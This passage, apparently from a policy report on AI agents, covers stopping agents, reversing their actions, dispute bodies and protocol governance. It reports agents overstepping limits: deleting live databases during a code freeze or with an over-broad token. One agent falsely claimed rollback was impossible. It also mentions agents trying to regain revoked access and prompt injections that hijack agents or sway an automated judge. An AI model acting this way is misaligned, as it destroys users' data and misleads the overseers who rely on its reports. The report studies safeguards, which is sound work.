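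Revoking credentials is a victim's quickest option because it doesn't require asking anyone, but it removes the agent's access without stopping the agent. When Hugging Face revoked its keys on 13 July, one agent took an error message from another system for a temporary overload and decided to wait for that system to recover. Another, whose token for a different service had expired, considered creating a new one. Hugging Face was fortunate that few agents were left by then, because a larger group might have found other credentials.

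Circuit breakers are for emergencies involving too many agents to deal with one by one. Chan gives the example of several businesses that use the same company's agent to manage their stock. An attacker plants one malicious instruction on a supplier's website and hijacks all their agents at once. If each business had to identify its own agent, collect evidence and wait for an answer, the damage would be done before most of them had finished.

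US stock exchanges use a circuit breaker that doesn't depend on reports. If the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, all the exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes. They halt it for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and close for the day if it reaches 20%. Everyone can see the index, nobody has to prove that a particular trader did anything wrong, and the 15-minute halts end automatically. A group of wholesalers could agree to hold all orders from agents for 15 minutes whenever those orders reached ten times their usual rate.

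Setting the trigger is harder for agents than for shares, because no single index measures their behaviour and a tenfold rise in orders may only mean that a sale has started. An attacker could also trip the breaker to block competitors' orders. The halt would stop legitimate agents as well as hijacked ones, which is tolerable for orders of flour but less so for orders of medicine.

Chan doubts that companies have enough reason to build such systems, because customers rarely base their choice of agent on how much it adds to risks that everyone shares. He thinks the case for government involvement is stronger here than for most other kinds of agent infrastructure, and notes that US regulators standardised stock-market circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash.

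An agent is hardest to stop when it runs on its operator's own computer. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so a suspension by one vendor might only have moved the agent to another. If the model had also run on the operator's machine, no vendor could have stopped it. An internet provider could have disconnected the operator's whole household, but someone would first have had to identify the household. GitHub could have closed the agent's account at any time, which would have ended its dealings with matplotlib, but the program would have kept running until its operator stopped it.

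## Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent doesn't repair the damage it has already done. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was nine days into a trial of Replit's AI coding agent when it deleted his live database. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing. The Greek Courier (2025) reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

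The agent wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases and that every version was gone. "The rollback did work," Lemkin wrote on 18 July, in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already listed database changes as reversible by rollback. According to Fortune (2025), Replit then began automatically separating customers' test and live databases, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

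A similar deletion on 24 April 2026 is better documented, because the hosting company published its own account. PocketOS makes software for running car rental companies. A coding agent in the Cursor editor was working on PocketOS's test system when it found an access token for Railway, which hosted the company's data. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the agent used it to delete the live database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but a command sent directly by software took effect at once. The command also made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data and now delays all deletions by 48 hours. But Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, and recovering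 the data could not restore the time the car rental companies had lost.

In both cases the data survived because the hosting company could still recover it, regardless of what the agent had said or done. An agent's statement about what can be undone is poor evidence.

### How far an action can be reversed

Actions differ in what can undo them and in what remains afterwards.

| Kind of action | Example | Remedy | What remains |
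|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable from a saved state | Deleting a database | Copying back a saved version | The outage, and the loss of any changes since the last save |
| Open to a compensating action | Booking a hotel room | Cancellation and refund | A fee, or a guest whom the hotel turned away |
| Retractable in part | Publishing an attack on someone | Deleting the post | Copies, and the opinions of people who read it |
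| Irreversible | Sending medical records to a stranger, or injuring someone with a robot | Compensation at most | The harm itself |

The same action can belong in different rows depending on how it is carried out. Railway's customers could reverse a deletion made in the dashboard but not one made through the programming interface. The options for undoing an action also depend on access. Software with full control of a file system can save old versions of everything, whereas software that only has a login to someone's email account may need to copy each message before deleting it. For leaks, the kind of information matters, since a company can replace a leaked password but a patient can't replace a medical history.

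### GoEx and the undo command

Much of the work on undoing agents' actions starts from the design in *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that would produce it. A user could therefore let the agent act first and review the outcome afterwards, provided that a bad outcome would be reversible or small. The paper's program, GoEx, sits between the model and the services it uses, and offers two ways to undo an action.

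The first method is versioning. A database can group changes into a transaction, which becomes permanent only when someone confirms it. GoEx leaves the transaction open until the user accepts the result or rolls it back. For files, it saves versions with Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. Versioning is dependable, but saved versions take up space, and other users of the database may have to wait while a transaction is open.

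The second is reversal, in which GoEx carries out the action immediately and asks the model for another command that would cancel it. The second command may need more detail than the first. To reverse "send a Slack message", for example, it may have to specify how many messages to delete. GoEx can try out a database command and its reversal on a small imitation of the database, and it records which reversals worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong the first time, but want it to be wrong "at most once". Even one mistake could do serious damage to a live customer database. The model also generates the imitation database, so one misunderstanding could spoil both the reversal and its test. Developers who want more certainty can supply their own list of reversals and restrict the agent to actions on it.

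For actions without an undo, GoEx limits the possible damage by restricting the agent's access, an approach called damage confinement. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not the risk of giving an agent access to her bank account. If she asks the agent to send a Slack message, GoEx finds the word "Slack" in her request and releases only her Slack credentials. This protects her bank account, but the agent can still send the wrong message on Slack. The paper describes GoEx's design but doesn't measure how often GoEx recovers from mistakes.

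### Undoing a trip

Suppose Maria, the planner at the events firm, asks her assistant agent to arrange a visit to a venue. The agent chooses the wrong week, then books a hotel room, reserves a seat on a flight, pays £180 for the seat and emails the dates to five colleagues.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for tasks like this. A developer first labels each of the agent's tools by whether its effects can be reversed. Bookings go through immediately, since the agent can cancel them later and needs the real confirmations to continue. The email waits in a queue, and the agent receives a notice saying so. Once all the steps are complete and no earlier task is still changing the same bookings, Atomix runs any checks the firm has added and then releases the email.

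If a check fails, Atomix discards the email and undoes each of the other steps before the ones it relied on. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) uses the same order. If the airline treats the refund and the seat as separate steps, the agent should get the refund before giving up the seat. Otherwise, if the refund failed, Maria would have neither the seat nor her money. The hotel and the flight don't depend on each other, so either can be undone first.

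| Order of undoing | A check catches the wrong week before the email goes out | Maria notices the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Email | Atomix discards it, and nobody has read it. | The agent sends a correction, but colleagues may have moved other meetings. |
| 2. Payment | The airline refunds £120 and keeps £60. | The airline refunds £120 and keeps £60. |
| 3. Seat | The airline releases it. | The airline releases it. |
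| 4. Hotel room | The hotel cancels it free of charge. | The hotel charges £40, because the free period has ended. |

The mistake costs £60 if the check catches it. If it doesn't, the mistake costs £100 and annoys some colleagues. Atomix would not detect the wrong week by itself, because it reacts to failed steps and similar technical problems. The firm would have to add a rule that compares the dates with Maria's calendar.

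Queuing also has limits. If the agent has to email the venue to ask which dates are free, it can't do anything useful until that email is sent. And if a task ends with two irreversible messages, Atomix has to send one first and can't take it back if the second fails permanently. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software on the agent's side can't solve this, because the receiving services would have to agree to accept both messages or neither.

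*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to secrets. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain an access key, summarises them and drafts a Slack message to the team. Each step looks routine, but the message may reveal the key, and restoring the files afterwards won't retract the message. Cordon makes file changes in a separate copy, holds outgoing messages and tracks which information each message came from. It can therefore block a message based on logs that contain a secret, even if the key no longer appears word for word.

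### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks, each with a harmful step. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful step every time, existing kinds of defence prevented 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon also passed all 15 checks of whether work could resume after a rollback, though these came from only five scripted failures. The researchers built the tasks themselves, so a perfect score is weak evidence that Cordon would stop harmful steps they didn't think of.

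A harder test of Atomix used simulated customer service tasks for an online shop. Each of the agent's tool calls had a 30% chance of going wrong, far more than one would expect in practice. With Atomix, the agent finished 17 of 30 tasks with nothing left to clean up. It did so on 16 tasks with a simpler method that returns to a saved point and replays the steps, and on at most two with the other methods.

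Atomix's advantage over replay was clearer with emails. In 500 trials, the agent tried to send an email that later turned out to be invalid, for instance because another step had failed. Atomix released none of these emails. Replay released 200, and a system that relied only on compensating actions released 400, since it could act only after the email had gone. Two other methods also released none, but they needed more code for each tool. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong label, Atomix released 300. The protection therefore depends on someone labelling every tool correctly before the agent starts. It also fails if the agent bypasses the labelled tools, as the one at PocketOS did by calling Railway directly.

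Often the agent doesn't know whether there is anything to undo. Suppose it charges a customer $1,200 for a subscription and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If it tries again, it may charge her twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fault on twelve simulated business tasks. Two small models completed about 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. When they simply tried again, they recovered about 21% of the time.

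The remedy is to attach a unique key to each request, so that a service that receives the same key twice acts only once. This raised the newer models' recovery rate to only 33%, because most of the simulated services ignored the keys. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise them, the rate rose to 97%. The models were the same, so nearly all of the improvement came from the services. The keys didn't help when a fault interrupted a change halfway, such as the conversion of a database. On the four tasks that allowed this test, retrying never worked with or without keys, and checking the state first worked in only 26% of cases. These figures are rough, because there were so few tasks and only one fault in each run.

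Restoring data can also confuse the agent. If the firm restores yesterday's files but not the agent's memory, that memory will still show today's work as done. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore returns both to the same point and keeps a note of the failed attempt, so that the agent can try something else. This works only where the system can save the whole environment, and it can't save a hotel's booking system, for example. Planarian, another 2026 system, saves local files and records a compensating action for each outside change. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Planarian assumes such actions exist and will succeed.

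Evidence from real use is scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory over long periods, found only 27 works on recovery among 435. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeds or how much it loses.

### Who bears the cost of an easy undo

A company can usually restore its own files without asking anyone, but cancelling an order involves the seller. Chan and colleagues expect some sellers to resist because they won't know which orders will last. The difficulty is mostly that the number of cancellations varies. Suppose the bakery gets 50 orders a week from agents. If customers cancel five every week, the owner can bake 10% less. If they cancel none one week and twenty the next, she will either run out of cakes or throw some away. A cut-off time and a cancellation fee would help her, as they help hotels, but they also make cancellation less useful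 to someone who discovers a mistake late. Somebody also has to review the requests. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in if the benefits to users outweigh these burdens, as US law already does for fraudulent card payments.

Easy reversal is also open to abuse, a problem that Chan and colleagues leave for further research. A competitor could have an agent reserve all of the bakery's capacity for Saturday and cancel on Friday evening. Honest users might cause trouble too. Mohammadi and colleagues designed Atomix partly for agents that pursue several plans at once, keep the best and cancel the rest. If Maria's agent holds rooms at eight hotels while it compares flights, then cancels seven without charge, its records will list seven successful reversals, even though some of those hotels may have turned away other guests. A limit on how many rooms one customer can hold would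 prevent this, provided the hotels could tell that all eight bookings came from the same customer, which again requires some way to link an agent to its principal.

Making actions reversible can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If mistakes are free to undo, users have less reason to watch their agents, and developers have less reason to build in oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing insurance terms, such as premiums, deductibles (the user pays the first part of each loss) and co-payments (the user pays a share of each loss).

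Suppose the events firm's agent gets one trip in twenty wrong and each mistake costs £500. If Maria spends £8 worth of her time checking each booking, the rate falls to one in a hundred. Checking prevents four mistakes in every hundred trips, which saves an average of £20 a trip, so she does it. If the firm can undo mistakes for free, checking saves it nothing, so she stops, and the average loss to airlines and hotels rises from £5 to £25 a trip. With a deductible of £250, checking saves the firm £10 a trip, so Maria has a reason to check again. With a deductible below £200, checking would save the firm less than the £8 it costs.

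A fixed premium wouldn't give Maria a reason to check, because the firm would pay the same whether or not she did. It would help pay for losses without preventing any. A £250 deductible would not cover a loss like Anna's $118 trail shoes. A co-payment of half the loss would suit both better, because Maria would still have a reason to check a £500 trip and Anna would get half her money back.

These terms affect the developer only if the developer also pays. Replit's chief executive did promise Lemkin a refund, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Chan and colleagues also ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on how reliable an agent has been. Customers of an agent that often booked the wrong week would then be unable to cancel, and would probably complain to its developer.

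## Complaints about harm done by an agent: who hears them and who can order a remedy

An injured party can easily get a refund or cancel a booking if the other side agrees, but otherwise needs someone else to decide the dispute and order a remedy. The best-known ruling on an AI system's mistake came from an online small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. The ruling concerned a chatbot, but much of its reasoning would apply to an agent.

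### A refund from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

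In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's false information to a customer as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

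Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and would have paid C$979.48 at the bereavement fare. Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88, which came to C$812.02 with interest and the C$125 tribunal fee. Air Canada had produced neither the contract terms it relied on nor any evidence of the bereavement fare. Rivers therefore accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 a flight, assuming that the airline would have produced better evidence if it had any.

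Hedley (2024), writing to fellow legal academics in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The case was easy to bring. The chatbot was on the airline's own site, so Moffatt knew whom to sue, and the airline owed its customer a duty of care. The tribunal worked from documents, and Moffatt didn't need a lawyer. The tribunal's order has the force of a provincial court order once filed with the court, and Air Canada does business in the province.

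### A stranger, an unknown operator and a border

Courts can also help people who were never customers. Two weeks after the Moffatt decision, the regional court in Kiel, Germany, ruled against a company that published information about businesses. Its software had attached a notice from a public register to the wrong firm, so its website reported that the firm was about to be struck off for having no assets. The process was fully automated, but the court held the company responsible because the company had chosen to rely on the software.

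In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley's discrimination suit proceed against Workday, whose software had screened his job applications to other companies. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. The judge made no finding in either ruling that Workday had discriminated. The appeals court that overturned the order against Perplexity's Comet in August 2026 also treated the assistant as a tool. Neither court treated the software as a party that could itself be held responsible.

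In all these cases the claimant knew which company was behind the software, but the bakery doesn't know who ordered the cakes. In England and the United States, a claimant can start a case against an unnamed person and ask the court to order a platform or internet provider to identify them. This is practical for a large fraud, but the bakery's legal fees would far exceed the price of the cakes.

Enforcing a judgment abroad adds another expense. Suppose the bakery is in Leeds and has lost £900, then discovers that the events firm is in Toronto. It could get a judgment in England, but if the firm had no money there, the bakery would have to ask a Canadian court to enforce it. The firm's lawyers would know that few owners would do this for £900.

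### Domain names

The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) lets trademark owners challenge the registration of a domain name that resembles their brand without going to court or finding the person who registered it. That person may be abroad and has often given a false name. ICANN requires registrars to include the policy in their contracts with customers, so anyone who registers a .com address accepts it in advance.

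Suppose the bakery has a trademark and somebody registers a near copy of its domain name to collect customers' card details. The case would go like this:

1. The bakery files a complaint with one of five approved providers. It must show that the name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.
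2. The registrar locks the name so the holder can't transfer it, and gives the provider the holder's contact details.
3. The holder has 20 days to reply. If no reply comes, the case continues.
4. One or three panelists decide from the documents, normally within 14 days. They can cancel the registration or transfer the name to the bakery, but they can't award money.
5. The registrar waits ten business days, then carries out the decision unless the holder has gone to court.

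Under ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2010), either side may take the dispute to court before or after the proceeding. A court can therefore correct a panel's mistake, although a domain-name holder with little money may be unable to afford the case.

The largest provider is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. WIPO lists its fee for a case about one to five domain names as $1,500 with one panelist and $4,000 with three. A case usually takes roughly 60 days, but complainants can now pay $4,000 for a decision in about 30 (Murphy, 2026, *WIPO doubles the speed of UDRP cases*). WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025 (Domain Name Wire, 2026, *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025*). The other providers together issued about 44% of that year's UDRP decisions (GigaLaw, *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall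 in 2025*).

The UDRP works across borders because its remedy applies to the domain name, which the registrar can transfer even if the holder gave a false address and never answered an email. The UDRP also covers only a narrow set of questions, which a specialist can usually answer from a short file, whereas a dispute over who changed an order from 30 cakes to 300 would take longer to decide.

Its fairness is less certain. Most cases end in transfer or cancellation, according to NIPC Branding's *Domain Name Disputes*, written by a WIPO panelist. Trademark owners may simply bring strong cases, but they also choose the provider and pay its fees, which gives providers a reason to please them. The law professor Michael Geist found in 2001 that complainants had won about 82% of cases at the two most popular providers and 63% at a third, eResolution, which closed that year. The gap may reflect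 differences in the cases.

Panels can declare that a complaint was itself an abusive attempt to take someone's domain name. They did so in only 1.3% of decisions in the second quarter of 2025, according to Isenberg (2025) in *Domain Dispute Digest*. The true share of abusive complaints may be higher, since a holder who doesn't reply can't point out the abuse.

### Social media decisions in Europe

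The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge an online platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. They can complain to the platform, go to court or take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. By September 2026 there were eleven such bodies, all free to users, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The platform pays the body's fees whatever the outcome.

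Most users who complain to a platform take the dispute no further. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, based on platforms' own filings, counts 14,989 disputes submitted to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Internal complaints still correct many mistakes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms overturned around 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested with them.

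Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, one of the busiest outside bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform's decision followed its own rules. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about 12,400 of them within the centre's scope. The centre made more than 10,200 decisions and took 65 days on average.

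In 7,378 of those decisions, Appeals Centre Europe found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. It reviewed the content in the remaining 2,907 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Counting the defaults as wins would give users a success rate of 88%, but that figure would mostly reflect the platforms' failure to supply content. This failure was most common in disputes over suspended accounts. More than 5,000 of these were within scope, and platforms supplied enough content to review fewer than 150.

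A default decision often achieves nothing, because none of these bodies' decisions bind the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that people who complained to User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, but its method doesn't explain these differences, since all the platforms dealt with the same body. The European Commission's external *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (November 2026) concludes that the system works but depends on good-faith cooperation.

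Lawmakers made the decisions non-binding because experts feared that binding ones would hand the work of courts to private bodies. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026), who heads Appeals Centre Europe, partly defends this arrangement, arguing that many decisions taken together reveal patterns that regulators can use. For example, the centre disagreed with platforms in 70% of cases where they had left up posts reported as hate speech. But Hughes also admits that most of the content in a large group of disputes from three campaigning organisations remained online, so the patterns may help later users without helping the person who complained.

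Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees also give dispute bodies a reason to pursue volume over quality. The economist Lenka Fiala and the law professor Martin Husovec had tested a dispute system in a laboratory game and found that it made platforms' decisions more accurate. In their version the decision was binding, and the complainant paid a fee that the platform refunded if the complaint succeeded. The DSA permits a small refundable fee, but users choose the body and prefer a free one. Hungary's body, the only one that charged users, dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues write from an industry partnership of the platforms that pay, and they offer no measure of quality, but Geist's figures suggest that letting one side choose the decision-maker deserves suspicion.

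| | Small claims tribunal in Moffatt | UDRP | DSA bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the other side is subject to it | Provincial law | The contract for the domain name | EU law |
| Complainant's fee | C$125, refunded in this case | $1,500 or more | None at present |
| What it can order | Payment, or doing or stopping something | Transfer or cancellation of the name | Nothing binding |
| Who carries out the decision | The losing party, or a court if it refuses | The registrar | The platform, if it agrees |

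### Rights to an explanation in EU law

EU law also gives people some rights against automated decisions. Suppose the events firm has an agent pick waiters for its parties, and the agent rejects Daniel without anyone reading his application. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law permits them or Daniel has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on the contract or his consent, Daniel can give his view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

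Daniel can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about credit checks by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a company must explain how it used the person's data in terms they can understand, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough. If the company claims an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

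The GDPR right to contest a decision doesn't apply if a planner at the firm really makes the choice herself. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. If a company relies on the output of a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 lets that person ask what part the system played and what the main reasons for the decision were. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. Article 86 doesn't give Daniel a right to have the decision changed.

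The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. A law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then, because it depends on the postponed rules on which systems count as high-risk.

Neither law would help the bakery much. An order for cakes isn't a decision about the owner, and companies don't have these rights. The agent's attack on Shambaugh probably wasn't a "decision" in this sense either, though other data protection rights might apply. The laws help Daniel more, but he has to know which company used the agent, and the first person to reconsider his rejection will work for that company. If he is still dissatisfied, he has to go to a regulator or a court.

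### A procedure for agents

No existing system fits the bakery's case, but a new one could combine the UDRP's power to carry out decisions with a fee closer to the tribunal's. The company that issues agent IDs could require every operator to accept a dispute procedure, as registrars do with domain holders. The bakery would accept it by filing a complaint, so the procedure would work between Leeds and Toronto without a treaty. It would not bind an operator who never applied for an ID, so a law might eventually have to impose the procedure on the platforms that run agents. The contract should let either side go to court, as the UDRP does, partly because EU consumer law treats many compulsory arbitration clauses as unfair.

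The procedure should begin with simple claims, for example that an agent placed an order with a bakery and nobody collected it, or that an agent kept contacting a business after a valid request to stop. In the bakery's case, the operator would pay the bakery first. It could then argue with its client and the developer about who caused the mistake, since it has contracts with them and the bakery doesn't.

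According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the evidence about an agent's purchase may be split among the user, the merchant, the payment company and the AI platform, each with a plausible account. The bakery has only the order and the emails, so the events firm should have to produce its log within, say, ten days. If it doesn't, the decision-maker should assume that the log supports the bakery. Rivers drew a similar inference against Air Canada, and the inference raised the award because his order was binding. Appeals Centre Europe does much the same when a platform sends nothing, but its decisions aren't binding, and many users who win still have a suspended account.

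Operators will object that their logs contain other people's data. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, an AFP report, quotes YouTube's complaint that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data. The centre reports that YouTube has since sent it content for the first time. In the cake example, the decision-maker would need only the log entries about one order. If those entries revealed the client's affairs, the decision-maker could withhold them from the bakery.

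A £900 claim should need only the ordinary civil standard of proof, that something is more likely than not. A valid signature from the firm's agent would usually be enough to prove whose agent placed the order, though the firm could try to show that someone had stolen its key. An order to shut the agent down everywhere should require stronger proof, as an emergency request for a full stop would.

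An independent person should decide each complaint, for a fee that doesn't depend on the outcome. The DSA already has this rule for the members of its dispute bodies, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. But the rule doesn't stop a body as a whole from competing for complainants. Assigning cases at random among several approved bodies would prevent this. It would also allow each body to charge complainants a small fee, such as £25, refundable if the complaint was reasonable.

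The remedy is the hardest part to copy from domain names, because the bakery wants money and has no use for an ID. The issuer could suspend the firm's IDs until the firm paid, but this would pressure the firm only if other businesses refused agents without IDs. A deposit or insurance would be more dependable. Chan and colleagues mention that identity binding could link an agent to an insurer that has assumed some responsibility for its actions. The bakery could then claim from the insurer even if the firm had closed.

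Either side should have a short time to appeal or go to court, perhaps ten business days, as under the UDRP. The deposit would stay frozen in the meantime. An order to stop contacting the bakery could take effect immediately, since obeying it for two weeks would do the firm little harm.

### Automated arbitration

A human decision-maker is expensive for a £900 claim. WIPO charges $1,500 for a case with a single panelist and pays the panelist $1,000 of it, though these cases raise simpler questions than many disputes about agents would. This cost is the main argument for having software do some of the work.

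In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises their claims, lets them check the summaries and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. Disputes about agents also tend to leave written records, but they lack the large collection of earlier decisions that construction has for developing such a system.

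Kleros, a service that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, has people judge disputes and automates the payment. The parties lock the disputed money in a program. Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens, and the program pays whichever side the majority favours. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, and those in the minority lose part of their deposit. This allows a decision to be carried out across a border, provided the money was locked up before the dispute began. But it rewards jurors for predicting one another's votes, even when that means choosing an obvious but mistaken answer.

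In *Judge AI* (2025), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in the precedent and in how sympathetic the defendant was. GPT-4o's decisions depended on the precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant was, while roughly the opposite was true of the judges' decisions. This result is more encouraging for using language models to decide claims that depend on a clear rule than for using them to decide claims about what was reasonable, such as whether a bakery with two employees should have telephoned before baking 300 cakes.

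An AI model that decides disputes may also favour one party because of the order in which it reads their documents. In a 2023 study, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of chatbot answers, and it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases when they swapped the order. Newer models may do better, and the study did not test legal disputes. A dispute body could check for this bias by running each case through the model twice, once with each party's documents first, and sending the case to a person if the results differed.

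The parties may also try to manipulate an automated judge. For example, an operator could hide a prompt injection in its log. AI-written filings are a problem even for human decision-makers. WIPO reports that a panel in 2025 called for closer scrutiny of them and warned that unverified ones "are unlikely to inspire confidence". The refundable fee would also discourage floods of AI-written complaints, just as a deposit would discourage floods of abuse reports.

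For small claims, the best arrangement may be an automated first decision that either side can appeal to a human reviewer for a further refundable fee. The dispute body should also send the reviewers a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. Otherwise it would learn about mistakes only from parties who could afford the second fee, which might not include the bakery.

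## Who should build and run these systems

A dispute body can suspend an agent's ID only if someone has issued one in a format the bakery's software can read. Whoever writes that format also decides things that affect the bakery, such as whether an order must name the firm behind it. Companies wrote most of the protocols agents now use, then handed several to shared bodies in 2025 and 2026. People disagree about whether the state should also keep a register of agents.

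### Votes, fees and specifications

Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, in April 2025. Two months later it gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after software shared by competing companies. In December the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, which took in Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP). A2A moved there in August 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, including direct competitors, and they would keep working together on it only if no single participant controlled it. AlgeriaTech News reports that the foundation grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 in about eight months.

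The foundation's members pay for it, and the price depends on how much say they want. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page lists these levels:

| Level | Fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Place on the Governing Board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat for each of eight members, with none left |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on the number of employees | None |
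| Associate (non-profits, universities and governments) | Free | None, and no vote |

The AAIF's Platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, names 18 new Gold members. At $200,000 each, they would pay $3.6 million in total, compared with $2.8 million from the Platinum members. But the only Gold representative he mentions on the board is Zhong Wu of Shopify. Nalley, an AWS executive, chairs the board.

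The board sets the foundation's strategy and budget and helps decide which new projects to accept, but it doesn't write the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP's governance rules, two Lead Maintainers and six Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on changes. The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. All eight hold their positions as individuals, so they keep them if they change jobs. The MCP governance proposal says this should "prevent capture by any single organization".

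Although maintainers vote as individuals, at least four of the eight worked for companies with guaranteed seats on the foundation's board. Nalley identifies one Lead Maintainer and one Core Maintainer as Anthropic staff and another Core Maintainer as working for OpenAI. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, an AWS engineer joined them in April.

Suppose a bakers' trade association wanted every order sent through MCP to name the operator. It could raise the problem in an interest group, work on a solution in a working group, and submit a formal proposal. The Core Maintainers would vote on it, and the Lead Maintainers could veto it. If the maintainers rejected the proposal, MCP's open licence would allow the association to publish its own version, but that version would be useless unless agents supported it.

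Before the August move, the charter of Agent2Agent (A2A) instead gave votes to companies, with one seat each for Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Four members made a quorum and decisions needed a majority of those present, so three companies could decide a vote if only four attended. The charter described this as a start-up arrangement. After 18 months, around the end of 2026, the committee would choose how to fill the seats.

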